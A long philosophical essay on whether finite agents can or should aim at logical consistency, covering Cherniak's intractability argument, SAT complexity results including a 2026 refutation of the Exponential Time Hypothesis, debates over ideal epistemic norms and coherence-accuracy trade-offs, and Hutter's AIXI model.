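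Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem in NP of deciding whether a set of sentences built from "and", "or", "not" and "if" can all be true together. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into SAT. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. The search for 300 friends is a case of one such problem, and there are tens of thousands of others. SAT remains NP-complete even when every sentence is an "or" of at most three parts, such as "the meeting is on Tuesday, or the lift is broken, or Ann is not coming". This restricted form is called 3-SAT. So an agent that could always tell quickly whether beliefs this simple were consistent could also quickly solve every problem in NP.

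The textbook method for SAT is a truth table, which has a row for every way the basic propositions could be true or false. Ben's beliefs about his meeting involve two propositions, so the table has four rows.

| The meeting is on Tuesday | It is in the large room | Belief: "It is on Tuesday" | Belief: "If it is on Tuesday, it is in the large room" | Belief: "It is not in the large room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
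| True | True | True | True | False |
| True | False | True | False | True |
| False | True | False | True | False |
| False | False | False | True | True |

No row makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. Each further proposition doubles the number of rows.

### A truth table the size of the universe

Cherniak calculated how large a set of beliefs an imaginary computer could check with this method if it were about as fast as physics might allow. The computer checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it runs for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

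1. A proton is about 10⁻¹³ centimetres across, so the computer checks about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second.
2. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
3. The computer therefore checks about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ rows altogether.
4. A table for 137 propositions has 2¹³⁷ rows, or about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, which the computer can just finish. A table for 138 has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which it cannot.

Doubling the computer's speed would raise the limit only from 137 propositions to 138. A million such computers would raise it by about twenty. For the same reason, the exact assumptions hardly matter. Cosmologists now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the limit from 137 to 136.

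People have far more beliefs than this. Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult has 100,000 items of general knowledge and more than two million memories of particular events.

The propositions in the calculation are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true, so someone who believed only 138 such propositions would have nothing to check. Checking is needed when the person also holds beliefs that connect the propositions, such as "if the dam breaks, the valley road will flood". Cherniak was criticising the strict principle of charity, which seems modest only when the examples are as small as Ben's.

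### The defence of heuristics

If the methods that never go wrong are all too slow, an agent may do better with a method that sometimes goes wrong. In his book, Cherniak defended such heuristics as a way of "avoiding computational paralysis while still doing better than guessing". He concluded that using a formally incorrect procedure need not be irrational. In 1988 he predicted that any program for the whole human mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning tractable but formally incorrect or incomplete.

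An incomplete procedure sometimes gives no answer, and an incorrect one sometimes gives a wrong answer. Suppose a detective wants to know whether four witnesses could all be telling the truth, so she spends ten minutes trying to think of a course of events that fits their statements. If she finds one, the statements are certainly consistent. If she doesn't, she can't be certain either way, so her method is incomplete. She may reasonably decide that someone is lying, but then her method is incorrect as well, because a more complicated story might have fitted. She will sometimes accuse an honest witness this way, but she will also solve some cases.

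In the 1970s and 1980s, experimenters found that people constantly use shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The experimenters often thought they were studying irrationality. Given how hard it is to keep beliefs consistent, Cherniak thought a finite creature might be right to use these shortcuts.

Intractability is a poor explanation of many of the errors people made in experiments, though, because the problems were tiny. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken former philosophy student called Linda. About 85 per cent of participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The problem involves only two propositions, so a four-row truth table would have been enough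 to show the mistake.

Cherniak's defender has to say that people generally judge by resemblance because exact calculation is usually infeasible, and that they keep doing so even on problems where it would be easy, rather than choosing a method for each problem. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the effort of switching between methods, and complexity theory does not establish it. Intractability also does not show that the heuristics people use are good, and finding a good heuristic can itself be intractable.

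### Faster methods and easier cases

The limit of 137 propositions applies to truth tables, and better methods already existed when Cherniak published his book. The mathematician John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 method by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time for 3-SAT grows like φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ, according to the open-problem entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. If we ignore smaller factors and assume Cherniak's computer takes one step in the time it took to check a row, the 1985 method could handle 197 propositions and the later one about 350. The choice of method matters much more than the speed of the computer, but both figures are still tiny.

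They are also guarantees for the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver assumes that one proposition is true, works out what else must then be true or false, and continues until two sentences conflict. It then finds the assumptions responsible and adds a new sentence that rules out that combination. One added sentence can eliminate an enormous number of rows. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software, sometimes with millions of propositions.

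Solvers have also settled hard mathematical questions. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to prove that any way of colouring each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue leaves some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, all one colour. The number of rows in a truth table for 7,825 propositions is 2,356 digits long. The solvers took about two days on 800 processor cores.

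The size of a set of sentences is a poor guide to how hard it is to check for consistency. Suppose someone claims to have put 21 pigeons in 20 holes with no two in the same hole. Anyone who can count sees that this is impossible. Written out for a solver, the claim uses only 420 propositions of the form "pigeon 3 is in hole 8". Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, in the proof system that clause learning relies on, the length of refutations of such claims grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver without some way of counting will therefore struggle to show that the claim is inconsistent.

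Large sets of randomly generated 3-SAT sentences are nearly always consistent if they have fewer than about 4.27 sentences per proposition, and nearly always inconsistent if they have more. The hardest sets tend to be near that ratio. Away from it, an agent could judge consistency from the ratio alone and almost always be right, though it would have no proof, so this is a very good heuristic in Cherniak's sense.

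It is hard to say how a person's beliefs compare with these cases. Most beliefs are only loosely connected. Someone's beliefs about her breakfast, for example, rarely bear on her beliefs about the Punic Wars. This should make many contradictions easy to find, so the calculation with 138 propositions probably exaggerates how hard it is to keep everyday beliefs consistent. But the ideal condition requires an agent to remove every inconsistency, including those that are hard to find, and people who do mathematics or draft tax law can easily acquire inconsistencies of this kind.

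### Does difficulty show what is rational?

In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Elijah Millgram (1991) criticised arguments that reject one way of revising beliefs because it is too hard and conclude that its rival must be the rational one. He was criticising Gilbert Harman's book *Change in View*, but some of his points also apply to Cherniak.

Millgram distinguished problems that are hard in practice, which a bigger and faster computer would solve, from problems that are hard in principle, which even a computer the size of the universe could not solve. Harman had argued that people should not revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because with n beliefs a single update could require 2ⁿ additions. Millgram replied that this is only the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other. For example, his beliefs about his corner shop bear on his beliefs about East Asian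 politics only through the belief that the newspaper it sells him is genuine. A Bayesian network records only the direct connections between beliefs. If there is never more than one path between two beliefs, the time an update takes is proportional to the length of the longest path in the network.

Harman also argued against keeping track of one's reasons. On one theory, a belief is justified only by the beliefs that support it, so a person must remember those. Harman thought this would clutter the mind, and preferred a theory on which people may keep a belief unless revising it would make their beliefs as a whole sufficiently more coherent. Millgram answered that a computer can easily keep track of reasons, but that measuring the coherence of a whole system of beliefs is probably hard in principle. It seems to involve calculating how reliably one belief supports another through all the paths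 between them, a problem at least as hard as any in NP. If so, Harman's theory is harder to follow than the one he rejected as too demanding.

Millgram concluded that such comparisons are in general hard to establish, partly because someone may find a good approximation for a method that looks hopeless. He also argued that the conclusion would not follow even if the comparison were right, and suggested that these arguments often address a question better suited to someone designing a reasoner than to the reasoner itself.

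Cherniak's claim that perfect consistency cannot be a condition for having beliefs still holds, because it does not depend on comparing methods. It requires only that people cannot meet the condition, and difficulty in practice is enough to establish that. His defence of heuristics is more open to challenge. His argument supports the cautious conclusion that using them "need not be irrational", but showing that a particular heuristic is the rational choice requires comparing it with the other methods available, including approximations to the exact one.

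### Would degrees of belief be easier?

An agent might hope to avoid the problem by giving up outright belief and assigning probabilities instead. But calculating probabilities is at least as hard as checking consistency. Take a set of sentences built from n basic propositions, and suppose that each proposition has a probability of ½, independently of the others. Every row of the truth table is then equally likely, so the probability that all the sentences are true is

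(number of rows in which they are all true) ÷ 2ⁿ.

For Ben's three sentences, the probability is 0 ÷ 4. It is above zero exactly when the sentences are consistent, so anyone who can calculate it can solve SAT. They can also count the rows that make the sentences true, which seems even harder.

Bayesian networks do not remove the difficulty in general. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in them is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed the same for approximations with guaranteed accuracy. Millgram's example of the shop and newspaper is easy to calculate because the beliefs form a simple chain. An agent whose beliefs connect in more complicated ways may have to use approximations with no guarantee of accuracy, which puts it in much the same position as the detective.

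### Logical omniscience and efficient reasoning

In 1950 Turing complained that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind as soon as the fact does. He called the assumption useful but false. Aaronson opens his essay with this remark and counts logical omniscience among the problems that complexity theory can help with. He names an article by Cherniak as one of the closest in spirit to his own work.

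Aaronson discusses omniscience using axioms that Alan Cobham gave in the 1960s. They define the functions a computer can calculate in polynomial time, but without mentioning computers or time. They allow us to feed the result of one function into another, and to repeat an operation provided the result never grows beyond a limit given by a function already in the class. We can therefore combine easy operations into other easy operations without making every computable function easy.

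Easy inferences can add up to very hard theorems. Cobham's axioms show that "easy" can be defined precisely so that many combinations of easy steps are still easy, which is close to what a theory of belief needs.

However, complexity theory applies to methods for solving whole families of problems, while Cherniak's question is usually about one person and one inference. Consider two programs for deciding whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, one that just prints "true" and one that just prints "false". Both finish instantly and one of them is right, but we don't know which. Complexity theory therefore can't measure how hard a single question like this is. It also doesn't determine the problem size at which an exponential method becomes too slow for a particular agent. That size depends on the agent's memory, speed and habits, so a theory of feasible inferences still has to take them into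 account.

### What the refutation of October 2026 changed

P ≠ NP would mean that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but it would not rule out running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2 to the power √n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where c is a fixed number above 0 that could be small.

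The hypothesis is false. On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes it, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Both algorithms also count the rows that make all the sentences true. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one reported in late November in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

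Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the running time is 2 to a power proportional to

n × (log log n) ÷ √(log n).

As n grows, the fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, which is why no fixed c can work. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant in front, it is still 1 when n is 65,536 and falls to about 0.13 only when n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with over 3,000 digits.

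The actual algorithm is even less useful at ordinary sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that the version achieving this bound searches exhaustively unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (basic propositions and sentences, in this section's terms). Lloyd estimates that the universe can hold about 2²⁹⁹ bits, so the algorithm would try every possibility on any problem that anyone could write down, and Cherniak's computer would gain nothing from it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow considers whether some version of the new method might help with practical problems, and predicts that it will never beat clause learning.

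The refutation therefore affects only one of the claims that someone might use to argue that consistency is out of reach.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can test every set of first-order sentences for consistency. | Proved in 1936 |
| A truth table for n independent propositions has 2ⁿ rows. | True by simple counting |
| Every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. | Refuted |
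| No algorithm for 3-SAT takes polynomial time in the worst case. | Open, and equivalent to P ≠ NP |

Cherniak wrote before anyone had formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so he could not have cited it. But a version of his argument that assumes consistency checks must take exponential time now needs the weaker premise that they take more than polynomial time, which is still unproved. The new algorithms also provide no faster way to solve many other NP-complete problems. Fortnow notes that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, is one of these, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many propositions.

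Even a proof of whether P equals NP might not settle much for finite agents. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that solvers could handle every problem people care about even if P differs from NP.

For human beings, the conclusion holds even without exponential growth. Suppose a person only compared each of her beliefs with each of the others. This takes about n²/2 comparisons, which any theorist would call efficient. If she had 100,000 items of general knowledge, the number Cherniak assumed, she would have about five billion pairs to compare. At one pair a second, without sleep, this would take her 158 years, and she would still miss every contradiction that involves three or more beliefs and no contradictory pair, including Ben's.

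## Should a finite agent still aim at the ideal?

A defender of ideal rationality can keep the ideal while accepting that nobody can remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which of two parts is better, and the factory has a reason to buy a more accurate lathe.

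A nearly cylindrical part usually works nearly as well as a perfect one, but it is less obvious that nearly coherent beliefs work nearly as well as fully coherent ones, or that trying to make one's beliefs more coherent will improve them.

### Judging people by a standard they cannot meet

Defenders of ideal norms separate judging a belief from telling someone what to do. David Christensen argued in 2004 that epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, need not grade people on effort. A man with an incurable delusion has irrational beliefs, although he cannot help having them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, based on a 1985 article by Richard Feldman and Earl Conee. Belinda has strong evidence that her son committed a crime, but it disturbs her so much that she cannot assess it properly. Her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty.

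Feldman and Conee also mentioned exam grades and artistic standards that most people cannot reach. The encyclopedia calls these examples weaker, because a teacher who set a standard that no possible student could meet would be unreasonable. The same doubt applies to Belinda and the deluded man, since other people could assess her evidence and do not share his delusion. So the examples show that one person's inability does not make her beliefs rational, but they leave open whether a limit that everyone shares would.

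Declan Smithies (2015) defended the more demanding claim that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. He argued that the justification for believing a logical truth comes from the logical facts, not from anything the thinker has done. On this view, everyone has justification for believing every theorem, but someone who cannot follow the proof cannot use that justification. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr (2022) likewise holds that ideal norms apply to actual people, even though they fail to satisfy them.

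An ideal that requires knowing every theorem is more extreme than those philosophers have traditionally used, because nobody could hope to achieve it. According to Pasnau's *Epistemology Idealized* (2013), epistemologists over the centuries have mostly begun by describing an ideal that human beings might hope to achieve, and then charted how people fall short of it.

### What incoherence costs

Even if we can judge people by an unreachable standard, we need a reason to make coherence that standard. The best-known reason is that incoherent agents can lose money and get nothing in return.

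The philosopher David Thorstad describes a suitable victim in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. She is choosing between three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She compares prices first, but if they differ by less than $1,000, she chooses the safer car. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are that close and the more expensive car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she also prefers C to A, which makes her preferences circular.

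A dealer can exploit this with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone where she started but poorer. Suppose he lets her exchange any car for another at the listed prices, plus a $50 fee. She starts with C.

1. She exchanges C for B, paying the $800 difference and the fee.
2. She exchanges B for A, paying the $400 difference and the fee.
3. She exchanges A for C, and gets back $1,200 less the fee.

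She again has C, and has lost $150. The fee never changes which car she prefers, so the dealer can start again.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone with incoherent credences (degrees of belief). Suppose Mia's credence that her train will be late is 0.7, and her credence that it won't be is 0.5. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the train is late, and 50 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends €1.20 to win €1.

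People rarely meet such dealers, and the car buyer would presumably notice that she was back where she started. A defender can reply that if she refuses the third exchange, she keeps a car she likes less than the one on offer. The trades only reveal a fault in her preferences, which give her no stable way to choose among the three cars.

The Dutch-book argument is weaker when the logic is difficult. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* explains that, under the classic argument, an agent must give every tautology a credence of 1. But if a tautology is so complex that nobody has recognised it as one, nobody knows which bets would exploit an agent who doubts it. A finite agent among other finite agents is therefore fairly safe from this kind of loss, unless it has a cleverer opponent.

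Removing the incoherence can also do more harm than leaving it in place. The car buyer's choices would never form a cycle if she always chose the cheaper car and looked at safety only when the prices were equal. But she would give up one and a half stars of safety to save $400, which Thorstad calls "quite a silly way to buy a car". With her original rule, she makes a better choice between A and B, but she risks losing money if she meets an unscrupulous dealer.

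She could instead decide that each star is worth $500 to her and subtract the value of each car's stars from its price, which gives $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C. She would then prefer A to C and C to B, and her preferences would no longer form a circle. This is well worth the effort for two features of three cars. Thorstad replies that agents often cannot consider all the available information, and I agree that it would be absurd to put a dollar value on every feature of every item in a supermarket. The example therefore supports his view better for small or complicated choices than for buying a car.

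### "Ought" implies "can"

According to a familiar principle in ethics, people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ten-ton truck that has pinned Abe to the ground while Beth stands nearby. Beth has no duty to lift the truck, because she cannot, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs.

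Cherniak relied on this principle when he argued that failing to make an infeasible inference does not count against a believer. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) applies similar reasoning to inquiry, the activity of working out what to believe or do. He writes in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), a post about the book, that rationality cannot require people to use methods beyond their abilities.

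Carr answers that "can" is very flexible. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, although she cannot do both. Carr follows a standard theory in linguistics, on which "ought" picks out the best of the possibilities left open once we hold certain circumstances fixed. We hold Kerry's distance from the library fixed in the second statement but not in the first, and we rank the possibilities by the same library rules in both.

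She thinks ideal and non-ideal norms of belief are related in the same way. Ideally, a person would never forget any of her evidence. If she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit the evidence she remembers. Non-ideal theorists take some of a person's cognitive limits as fixed, while ideal theorists take none.

This is a good account of how people use the word, and Cherniak could accept most of it. His own norm, pragmatic rationality, takes the agent's memory and time as fixed. He also allows that we might criticise someone for an inconsistency and still call her rational given her practical limits. But if the two kinds of "ought" are compatible, the ideal one cannot show that a finite agent should try to be coherent, any more than the six o'clock deadline shows that Kerry should start running.

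### Clutter

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. This is a separate objection because it applies even to inferences that people can easily make. Jane Friedman has examined a strict version of the principle, which forbids a person to believe anything that serves none of her interests. If this version is right, deductive closure is forbidden as well as impossible. Closure would require anyone who believes that the library has shut to believe also that either the library has shut or Napoleon was Dutch, and few people have any interest in that.

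Defenders of the ideal can avoid this objection by making their norm conditional. In Carr's description, an ideally rational believer must be fully confident of a theorem if she has any attitude towards it. She can meet that requirement by having no opinion about Napoleon and the library. An agent with unlimited memory would also have no reason to worry about clutter.

But the conditional norm is no easier to satisfy when the question matters. Once a number theorist wonders whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, she has an attitude towards it. If the conjecture follows from axioms she is certain of, the norm requires her to be certain of it immediately.

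### Which limits count as an excuse?

Carr's main argument for studying the ideal is that non-ideal norms depend on convention. People usually accept poor memory and slow calculation as excuses for a mistaken belief, but not prejudice or an inflated opinion of one's driving. She sees no sharp line between the accepted excuses and the rejected ones. Many biases are as universal as forgetting, and people can improve their memory with practice, just as they can reduce a bias.

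Ordinary standards can even forbid inferences that the ideal allows. Carr discusses an imaginary mathematician who goes directly from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, with no intermediate steps. Most people would call this a lucky guess and his belief irrational, although the inference is valid and an ideal reasoner could make it. Carr explains this by people's need to trust one another's reasoning, which leads a community to settle on a small set of rules that its members can check, though another set might have worked equally well.

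Cherniak's account gives a partial answer. Whether an inference is feasible for someone depends on their memory and time, which are facts about them, not conventions. Someone who expects tails after five heads usually has enough memory and time to avoid the mistake, so the bias does not excuse them. Carr is right that this does not settle everything. Someone who cannot follow a proof today might be able to after a year's study, and we have to decide whether to count only their present abilities or also those they could acquire.

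She concludes that only ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they depend neither on convention nor on a choice about which limits to take as fixed. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that idealised theory alone cannot establish robust norms, because we also need to check that its central results still hold in other conditions. This seems the right test, because a norm independent of convention is not much use to finite agents if its advantages disappear as soon as they fall slightly short of it.

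### Judging beliefs and judging reasoning

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. Carr and Smithies ask how good a set of beliefs is, whereas Thorstad asks how an agent with limited time and ability should go about forming beliefs. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)* he complains that the usual picture of rationality as coherence requires the same of toddlers and toads as of adults, but he does not claim that coherence is the wrong standard for the beliefs themselves. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* he insists on judging a belief separately from the process that produced it, since either can be rational when the other is not.

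Suppose a doctor in a busy emergency department believes both that Khan is on duty on Friday and that Khan is on leave all week. She would have noticed the conflict if she had stopped to review what she knew about the rota, but she had a patient to treat. Her beliefs are inconsistent, which is a fault by the ideal standard, but she was right not to stop. Thorstad thinks many irrational beliefs are like this, because people could have avoided them only by reasoning irrationally. He therefore criticises the beliefs and not the person who holds them.

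His view depends on treating inquiry as a practical activity, which we should judge by its results like any other. Peláez points out in *What Makes Inquiry Distinctive* that this challenges a widely held assumption in epistemology, that inquiry has its own special norms, as belief does. A critic who keeps that assumption could say that the doctor did the right thing as a doctor but inquired badly. This seems forced, because she was not inquiring into the rota at all.

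Many theorists who accept that people cannot be fully coherent still want them to be as coherent as they can. Thorstad argues that this is bad advice, because the ways of thinking that produce the most accurate beliefs often do not produce the most coherent ones.

One of his examples is a shopper who buys cereal every week. She compares the brands carefully on her first visit, chooses muesli, and then buys it by default. The boxes gradually shrink and the price rises. She notices, but reconsiders only after enough time has passed, and then switches to granola. Neither the cereals nor her tastes have changed since the previous week, so her last two choices conflict. She could have avoided this by applying a simple rule every week, such as always buying the higher-quality brand, but then she would have kept buying the muesli however small and expensive the boxes became.

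The same thing happens with beliefs. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport or is a national capital. If she stops at the first clue that favours either city, her judgements will never form a circle, such as ranking city A above B, B above C, and C above A. If she waits until one city is two clues ahead, Thorstad expects her to be more accurate in many cases, but her judgements may then form a circle.

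Thorstad also cites evidence that nonhuman animals show fewer inconsistencies of this kind than people do, and notes that nobody has credibly documented any in plants. Agents that consider very little have few opportunities to contradict themselves, so an agent's coherence is a poor measure of how well it thinks.

These examples show that the trade-off exists, but not how common it is. Thorstad acknowledges that measuring the effect of a whole set of strategies over a person's lifetime would be extremely difficult. Still, even occasional trade-offs refute the advice to be as coherent as possible.

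### Gas laws or phlogiston?

Zynda's machinist has a specification that real parts can approximate. Cherniak doubted that people approximate ideal rationality in this way, so he often compared it to phlogiston theory rather than the ideal gas laws.

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. It ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals put both back:

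(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

In the van der Waals equation, a measures the attraction between molecules and b measures their size. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. In a thin gas the two corrections hardly matter, so the ideal gas law is nearly right. Nobody could correct phlogiston theory this way, because phlogiston does not exist.

In 1994 the philosopher Cliff Hooker used a theory of idealisation in science to explain why Cherniak's comparison mattered. Some idealisations are reversible because they change only quantities, and scientists can undo them by putting the missing quantities back. Others are irreversible because they remove structure that the theory needs. Hooker thought Cherniak's arguments made most sense as a claim that traditional theories of rationality are irreversible idealisations.

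A simplification can remove something essential, as an example from fluid dynamics shows. In theory, a ball moving steadily through an unbounded fluid with no viscosity meets no drag. Air has very little viscosity, but a ball moving through it meets considerable drag, and reducing the viscosity slightly would not make the drag disappear. So the zero-viscosity theory is wrong about drag in air, even though it describes a fluid that is almost like air.

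The effort of thinking seems to work in a similar way. However much memory and speed an agent has, if its beliefs and interests are rich enough, it must still choose which inferences to attempt and when to stop. A theory in which thinking takes no time or memory leaves out these choices. Cherniak's creature with the resources of a galaxy would be closer to us in this respect than to an ideal agent.

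Hooker drew a more radical conclusion than Cherniak. He thought philosophers should move away from theories that identify rationality with following formal rules, and that this would change the philosophy of science as well. His distinction supports a more limited conclusion when we apply it to one problem at a time. If someone makes a small arithmetical error in valuing a €10 gamble, the ideal model is nearly right and we can correct for the error. But the model doesn't give us even an approximate explanation of why she was thinking about the gamble and not about her rent, because an ideal agent would have thought about both.

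The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that physicists regard a model with friction as an improvement on one without it, while many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. There may not be a single ideal to approximate. The philosopher John Pollock argued that we have no reason to expect an optimal plan to exist, and if every plan could be better, there is no best plan for an agent to come close to.

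### Does getting closer to coherence help?

The case for approximation is much stronger for credences, because we can calculate how changing them affects their accuracy. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that less incoherent credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

A simple measure of inaccuracy is squared error. For each statement, take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and add up the results. If Mia's train is late, her credences of 0.7 and 0.5 have an error of

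(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

If it is not late, the error is 0.7² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74. The table shows what happens if she lowers both credences by the same amount until they add up to 1.

| Credence that the train will be late | Credence that it will not | Error if it is late | Error if it is not | Certain loss on the two bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 20 cents |
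| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 10 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | None |

Mia becomes more accurate whether or not the train is late. She also benefits from going only halfway to the ideal.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, generalised the example by proving that, for suitable measures, an agent with incoherent credences always becomes more accurate by moving them in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's wider argument needs a small change, but similarly says that some way of moving incoherent credences towards coherence makes them more accurate and reduces the losses from Dutch books.

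Becoming coherent does not always make an agent more accurate. Suppose Mia has a credence of 0.9 that the train will be late and 0.4 that it will not, and she lowers only the first, to 0.6. Her credences are now coherent. But if the train is late, her error has risen from 0.17 to 0.32, because she lowered her credence in the true outcome instead of the false one.

This repair reduces Mia's error from 1.17 to 0.72 if the train is not late, but increases it if the train is late. On average, it reduces her error only if the real chance that the train will be late is below 75 per cent. She could avoid this risk by lowering both credences by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25, which reduces the error by 0.045 whether or not the train is late.

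The safe repair is easy to find when there are only two credences, but with many it can be as hard as checking consistency. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 1 to every sentence in a set. These credences are coherent exactly when all the sentences can be true together. A method that always found the nearest coherent credences would leave them unchanged if and only if they were already coherent, so it could also solve SAT. De Bona and Staffel's theorem guarantees that a good direction exists, but a finite agent may be unable to find it.

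This is also how Thorstad reconciles their theorem with his trade-off. The theorem compares sets of credences and ignores how an agent would get from one to another. To have more coherent credences in general, a person would have to change how she thinks, and she may lose more accuracy from that change than she gains from the extra coherence.

A finite agent should therefore repair an incoherence when it notices one and can see an easy fix, as Mia can. Searching for hidden incoherences is often a poor use of its time. If Mia makes her original credences coherent, she reduces her error by only 0.02. If she looks at the departure board instead, sees that the train is delayed, and moves to 0.95 and 0.1, her credences still do not add up to 1. But if the board is right, her error is 0.0125, compared with 0.32 for the coherent credences she could have worked out without looking at it.

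## What do the ideal-agent models of AI theory assume, and can they be made finite?

Mia can spend a spare minute correcting her credences or looking at the departure board. The best-known ideal agent in AI theory never faces such a choice, because thinking takes it no time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, named this agent AIXI and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He offered it as a mathematical definition of the problem AI research is trying to solve, and accepted that nobody could build it.

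Other researchers have since tried to describe good reasoning for agents with limited computing power. Finite machines can run some of their models, but the models guarantee good behaviour only in the long run.

### AIXI

In each cycle, AIXI performs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI chooses its actions to get as much total reward as it can over a lifetime of m cycles. It has no prior description of its environment and assumes only that a computer program could generate it.

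AIXI therefore considers every possible program. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter took this preference for simple explanations from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. In cycle k, AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its history so far. It then compares plans, each of which specifies what to do after every possible observation, and finds the plan p with the highest value of

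w(q₁)V(p, q₁) + w(q₂)V(p, q₂) + …

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the remaining programs, w(q) is the weight of program q, and V(p, q) is the total reward from cycle k to cycle m if AIXI follows plan p in the environment that q generates. AIXI performs the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can press one of two buttons. For simplicity, suppose also that only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. If the shorter program is correct, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. If the longer program is correct, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 10. In units of 2⁻¹³, the left button scores 8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8, and the right button scores 8 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though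 it gives more weight to the program under which that button gives no reward.

No computer can carry out this calculation in full. AIXI would have to run infinitely many programs to see which fit its history. Some would run for ever without producing the next observation, and Turing's 1936 result implies that no algorithm can identify them all. Hutter noted that an algorithm could keep revising its answer until it settled on AIXI's action, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

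Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even this is too optimistic for an agent with an unlimited future. One difficulty is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and it is very hard to tell whether they are. They also showed that, if the theory defines value differently, an algorithm can settle on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. They think an ideal that nobody could approximate even in this weak sense would be useless for guiding practical research.

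One of Hutter's examples shows that AIXI ignores the difficulty of calculation. Someone encrypts a message with RSA, a cipher that is secure only because nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Given the encrypted message and the public key, AIXI needs to observe almost nothing more to decrypt the message, because the key already determines the factors. Hutter deliberately separated how much an agent has to observe from how much it has to calculate, and AIXI minimises only the amount of observation. It is logically omniscient about RSA, just as Savage's ideal bettor is about π.

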